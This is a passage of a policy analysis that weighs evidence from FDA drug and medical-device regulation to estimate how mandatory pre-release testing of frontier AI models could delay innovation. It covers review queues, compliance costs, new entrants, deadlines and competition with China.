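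Losing those drugs would have mattered little if they did not work. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned the truth, but sales barely fell. Using the American Medical Association's drug guide, he found reason to question 16 of 80 drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962, because they were unproven or no better than a cheaper alternative, and only 9 of 94 introduced from 1964 to 1970. Even so, he calculated that the money wasted on such drugs had stayed at about the same fraction of the benefits from new drugs. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would probably have produced much the same data.

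He estimated that consumers lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and another $50 million because drug companies had less competition. Consumers saved at most $150 million on ineffective drugs, and probably less than half that. The net effect was like a 5 to 10 per cent tax on Americans' spending on prescription drugs.

### How much of the decline did the law cause?

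Peltzman's equation rests on 15 yearly observations and counts the effects of anything else that changed after 1962 as effects of the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list several other possible causes. Researchers might have already found the drugs that were easiest to find. Thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious whatever Congress did, and better science might have led companies to run more safety tests voluntarily.

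They separated the law's effect from these other causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which regulated drugs much less strictly in the 1960s. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the other causes affected both countries equally, the American law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Their full analysis estimated that the law multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3 over the first decade, accounting for more than a third of the total rise. This estimate is more believable than Peltzman's, but still large.

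The FDA replied to Peltzman that the number of important new drugs had held steady and only minor ones had declined. Seidman reports that Peltzman answered that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a significant fall. They could not settle the matter because experts disagreed on which drugs were important.

Some of the delay came from how the FDA used its new discretion. Grabowski and colleagues put the average approval time at seven months in 1962 and 27 months after 1967. Between 1968 and 1972, the agency approved no new heart drugs. Several FDA staff told Seidman that one official had been able to block these drugs and believed that doctors already had enough of them. The 1962 law did not require this, but the agency no longer had a deadline for decisions. S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal testing bill, has no deadline either.

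Officials who can refuse a product have a reason to be slow. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise the agency for approving a drug and none to ask why it had failed to approve one. An AI evaluator that cannot block a release has less reason to stall, because the developer makes the decision and takes most of the blame. This is a good reason to keep evaluation separate from licensing.

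The 1973 study left out drug safety. Peltzman considered it in a longer study, concluding that the law had so far brought no significant safety benefit, though Seidman describes that study as highly speculative. The Cato Institute (2024) knows of no published study showing that drugs are safer today than in the thalidomide era. The lack of such a study does not show that they are no safer. Cato also points out that the main changes in 1962 concerned effectiveness. AI bills mostly concern danger, and none would stop Larch, the invented developer from earlier, from releasing a model merely because it was useless. The drug studies therefore measure the cost of a heavier requirement than most of these bills contain.

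### Fees, deadlines and Vioxx

In 1992 Congress tried to speed up drug review without lowering the standard for approval. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers, and the agency commits to deciding most applications within six to ten months. If the agency misses a deadline, the drug is not automatically approved.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews were worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies. They subtracted the harm from approved drugs that later proved dangerous, but they measured it with voluntary reports to the FDA, which miss most cases. This method gave 1,349 deaths for Vioxx, a painkiller that caused heart attacks. Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) had instead compared patients in a large Californian health plan. Their results imply about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths nationwide,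 although an FDA official dismissed the figures because the model behind them relied on too many assumptions.

Even at the lower value of $100,000 per year of life, the harm from Vioxx comes to about $32 billion, enough to cancel the whole benefit of faster review. This counts against the 1992 law only if a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market, which is unclear. But it shows that one rare mistake can outweigh the benefit of years of faster reviews. The same would be true of releasing a frontier model that helped someone start a pandemic.

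Deadlines can also make reviews worse. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that FDA approvals bunched just before the deadlines and that drugs approved in those last weeks had more safety problems later. An AI tester under a deadline would also be tempted to rush. But unlike a licensing official, who has to answer yes or no, a tester that only reports findings can say which tests it did not finish.

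### The first device of its kind

Medical devices may be a better guide to AI than drugs. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* explains that devices are much more varied than drugs and that the FDA has regulated them for less time. Reviewers therefore more often meet a product they have no settled way to assess.

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied how long companies waited for approval of high-risk devices. Her data covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories from 1977 to 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). Approval took 34 per cent, or 7.2 months, longer for the first device in a category than for later ones. By a rough calculation, that delay cost at least 7 per cent of the total expense of bringing a new device to market. It also used up 16 to 21 per cent of the time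 the first company could expect to have the market to itself, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*.

Stern found that approval times depended little on how new a device's technology was, but fell meaningfully once the FDA published objective guidelines for that kind of device. Companies and reviewers had apparently lost time working out what evidence would be enough. If AI testing works the same way, publishing the tests and thresholds would be one of the easiest ways to shorten it, but the White House's testing framework is secret.

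The study measures delay but not whether the reviews protected patients. Grennan and Town's *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality Information* comes closer to weighing delay against protection by comparing the United States with the European Union, which requires less testing of devices before sale. They find that the extra American testing produced valuable information about which devices worked well. In their model, which accounts for later entry and higher costs, the American rules were about as strict as they should be, and Europe would have gained from more testing.

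The medical evidence does not support a general rule that less testing is better, and some of it is weak. Companies complained when the European Union tightened its device rules. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* reports a survey in which 81 per cent of respondents called the new rules challenging. But *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that until 2026 the claim that delays under the new rules reduced innovation rested largely on what companies said about themselves.

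### Where AI differs

A successful drug can sell for decades, while a frontier model may lead the market for only a few months. If Larch expects its model to lead for six months, a 45-day delay that its rivals avoid will use up a quarter of that lead. A pioneering device that waited 7.2 months lost a smaller share of its head start. Larch's loss would be much smaller if every rival had to wait as well, but larger if testers spent longer on the first model with a new ability than on its imitations.

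AI models also differ from drugs in that developers keep changing them after release, so a test result can go out of date within weeks. But developers can also repair a model that is already on sale. Anthropic, for example, trained a new filter for Claude Fable 5 in less than three weeks. When a company can fix a problem that quickly, testing before release is less useful and monitoring afterwards is more useful, except for models with published weights.

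Drug companies also know roughly what a good trial looks like, while AI testers have no agreed test for loss of control. But AI tests are quick. Rising and Moscovitch (2015) found in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* that the median main trial for an innovative device took three years. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published their hacking assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's launch. An AI review could take years only if testers left models in a queue or had to measure how long-term use affects people.

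The last difference is in who gets hurt, which affects how far Peltzman's method applies. He valued drugs by what buyers would pay for them, which is reasonable when the buyer gets both the benefit and most of the risk. If an attacker uses Larch's model to shut down a town's water, most of the people affected will never have been Larch's customers, and the model's sales would not reflect their loss. A study of AI testing that copied Peltzman's method would miss the main benefit of testing, which is preventing harm to people like these.

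Delay can also hurt people who don't use the product. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the rapid approval of vaccines in 2020 had enormous benefits, partly because it helped the whole economy. A model that finds software flaws could protect people who never use it, if defenders get it before attackers do. Early release to trusted partners, as in the June 2026 executive order, would preserve much of this benefit while testing continued.

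### The wait

"Delay" in this debate can mean the time a product waits, the money a company spends on compliance, or the products that nobody develops because the wait and expense seem too great. A rule can cause little of one kind of delay and a lot of another.

The delay depends first on how much the outside testing overlaps with the developer's other work. Suppose Larch needs 30 days for its own final tests and a law gives outside testers 45 days, as Senator Warner's September bill would. If both start on the same day, the law delays release by 15 days. If the outside testers cannot begin until Larch has finished, the delay is 45 days. If Larch can give them a nearly final version 15 days before its own tests start, there is no delay.

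A fixed delay also does not accumulate from one release to the next. Larch can train its next model while testers examine the current one, so a company that releases a model every six months can still do so, with each release 15 days later than it would have been. Larch loses some sales and some early customer feedback, and losing the feedback may slow its research a little.

Queues are more dangerous. As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose one tester reviews models in the order they arrive, and both arrivals and review times are random. If the tester can finish μ reviews a year when busy, and developers submit λ models a year, the average time from submission to result is 1 / (μ − λ) years. The share of models that take longer than t years is e^(−(μ − λ)t).

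| Reviews the tester can finish in a year | Models submitted in a year | Average time to a result | Share taking over 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 52 days | 42% |
| 12 | 10 | 6 months | 78% |
| 15 | 10 | 73 days | 54% |
| 20 | 10 | 37 days | 29% |

A tester that can complete 12 reviews a year takes about 30 days for each one. At five submissions a year, a model waits another 22 days for its review to start. At ten, it waits about five months, even though the tester has enough capacity for all ten. This happens because a tester with little slack falls behind whenever several models arrive together or one review runs long, and it takes a long time to catch up.

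Raising capacity by a quarter, from 12 reviews to 15, cuts the average time from six months to 73 days. Hiring more testers is therefore likely to help innovation more than shortening the tests. The 1992 drug law took this approach by charging companies fees to pay for reviewers.

In practice, developers could book testing slots in advance, which would shorten the queue, but they also tend to release models in response to one another, which would lengthen it. If developers could release after 45 days whether or not testing was finished, the tester would drop the expired reviews and the queue would be shorter than in the table, but a large share of models would still go on sale only partly tested.

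Demand for testing could also grow fast. Epoch AI's projections imply that between 2027 and 2030, more than 50 new models a year will be trained with over 10^26 operations. A tester that could finish 12 a year would never catch up. A law covering all of those models would require either many more testers or a way to send only the most capable models for full review.

Direct evidence about AI is very thin because no American law has yet made a developer wait for an outside test. There is no AI equivalent of Peltzman's yearly counts or Stern's 847 approvals. The government's interventions over Fable and GPT-5.6 held up each model for less than three weeks, but those decisions were improvised and are weak evidence about a routine process. CAISI completed roughly two evaluations a month between its first agreements and May 2026, but it has not said how long each took or whether any developer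 delayed a release for one.

Medical AI is the closest existing test of whether review before release slows AI development. Stern observes in *The Regulation of Medical AI* that regulators already treat a large and growing number of AI tools for diagnosis and treatment as medical devices. Review before sale has therefore not stopped companies from developing these tools, though nobody knows how many more there would have been without it. Most of them do one narrow job, which makes them much easier to test than a frontier model.

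### The expense

Paperwork for drugs grew sharply in the 1960s. According to Seidman, Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new product in 1958 and more than 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, for an anaesthetic ten years later. AI companies fear a similar increase.

Testing a frontier model seems to cost little compared with training it, though the evidence is limited. METR's assessment of Anthropic took six person-months of work. If Larch paid $500,000 for a similar assessment and spent three times as much on its own engineers' time, the total of $2 million would be 2 per cent of the cost of a $100 million training run. Larch would spend some of that on testing even if it were not required.

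Published estimates of compliance costs are forecasts, and most cover AI other than frontier models. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that the AI Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance, for a total of 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. The Commission had a reason to be optimistic because it was costing its own proposal, and its estimate covered products like recruitment software. Critics of regulation cite Will Rinehart's estimates of what American AI bills would cost, but these were also made before anyone had complied with the laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so researchers could now ask companies what they have spent on compliance.

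### New entrants

Drug regulation seems to have favoured large companies. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational firms after 1962. Stern found a similar pattern in devices, where financially constrained companies' share of pioneers was 25 to 52 per cent lower than their share of later entrants. Pioneers faced a longer and less predictable wait for approval, which small companies could less easily afford.

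Founders also avoid products that fall under rules they do not understand. *Stuck in translation* quotes the chief executive of one digital health start-up, who said other start-ups had recommended "avoiding regulatory-heavy pathways as much as possible". A regulator would never see a product that such a company decided not to build, so this loss is the hardest to measure.

A start-up that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford a test, so the wait would be a bigger problem than the fee. If it spends $5 million a month and has one product, a six-month queue costs it $30 million before it earns anything, while Google could cover its expenses with income from its other businesses. Lawmakers who want to help new entrants should care more about deadlines and testing capacity than about fees.

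Testing can also help an unknown company. A bank that has never heard of Larch may hesitate to use its model when it already trusts a famous rival. A credible outside evaluation gives the bank a reason to consider Larch. Carpenter and colleagues (2010) made this argument about regulation in general, suggesting that public confidence in approved products can encourage new firms to enter a market. This benefit depends on buyers seeing and believing the findings, so secret tests would help new entrants very little.

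### The case against prior approval

Adam Thierer (2025), a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, made the broader case against testing rules in testimony to Congress. He contrasted America's "try-first" approach to technology with Europe's "regulate-first" approach, which he said treats entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent". He argued that complicated requirements hurt small companies most and that Europe's rules had devastated its digital economy. In earlier testimony, he asked whether AI would be "born free", as he says the internet was, or in a "regulatory cage". He argued that existing law could deal with AI's harms through product recalls, defect lawsuits and consumer protection.

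The American record in software is impressive, and it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on people who want to change the approach that produced it. But Europe's weaker record in software is poor evidence that required testing slows innovation. Few of Europe's digital rules required anyone to test ordinary software before release, and European technology companies have also faced scarcer venture capital and a market divided by language.

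Relying on existing law works best when a company can pay for the harm it causes. A developer whose chatbot gives bad financial advice can compensate the customer. It could not compensate the victims of a pandemic its model helped cause, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. Nor can a developer recall a model once its weights are published.

Thierer's proposals leave room for a good deal of federal oversight. He wants NIST and CAISI to oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and says Congress could give them more authority and money. He mainly objected to prior approval and a patchwork of state laws. A federal test with a deadline and no veto might not be what he had in mind, but it avoids most of those problems.

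Frazier (2025), in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, worries more about lasting mistakes. Innovation builds on earlier innovation, so slowing it today also slows it later, and laws are hard to repeal. He would run AI rules as experiments, with a clear hypothesis, data on the results and an expiry date. S. 2938 has an expiry date, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't. Either could easily require testers to record when each model arrived, when its review started and ended, and whether the developer postponed the release. After two or three years, Congress would have the evidence on delay it now lacks.

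### Competition with China

Thierer and Frazier both warn that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Frazier argues that falling behind would be dangerous because American defenders need the best AI to detect deepfakes, monitor cyberattacks and respond to new weapons.

How much testing would reduce the American lead depends on the length of the delay. CAISI estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. If every American developer had to release its models 45 days later, the lead in publicly available models would shrink once by about a month and a half, not by that much again with each new model. Most of the proposals would also let developers keep using their models in-house during the tests, so research could continue. The government could use the time to prepare its own defences.

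A six-month queue would use up most of an eight-month lead. So could a licensing system that made models wait for standards nobody knew how to write. The argument about China is therefore strong against open-ended approval and fairly weak against a short review with a firm deadline. China also makes its own companies wait before they release a public chatbot.

The argument also assumes that an American model released sooner helps mainly Americans. If thieves or foreign rivals can copy it, or if attackers can get past its safeguards, an early release may help China too. Testing that found such a weakness before release would protect America's lead.

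### Trust and backlash

Supporters of testing reply that AI companies need public trust as well as speed. Frazier, who is wary of early regulation, agrees that AI will spread through the economy only if its use "earns public trust". Regulation has sometimes helped an industry. *Impact of Regulatory Changes on Innovations in the Medical Device Industry* cites twentieth-century British pharmaceuticals as an example but warns that direct causes are hard to detect. It is plausible but unproven that testing would increase adoption of frontier AI, since few customers have been able to read the results of any pre-release test.

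The argument about backlash has better support, much of it from Peltzman's own account. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on drug prices and exaggerated claims since 1959, but Peltzman doubts that Congress would have passed the 1962 law without thalidomide. The FDA had already kept that drug off the market, and the new requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with birth defects. A scandal about safety led Congress to pass a much broader law, which it kept for decades despite evidence that the law was depriving patients of useful drugs.

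Something similar could happen to AI. After a serious attack, Congress might quickly pass the strictest bill available, written before anyone knew which tests worked. A modest testing law might not prevent this, because testers will miss some dangers and the public may blame them when they do. But it would make an attack somewhat less likely and give Congress several years of test results to consult if one happened anyway.
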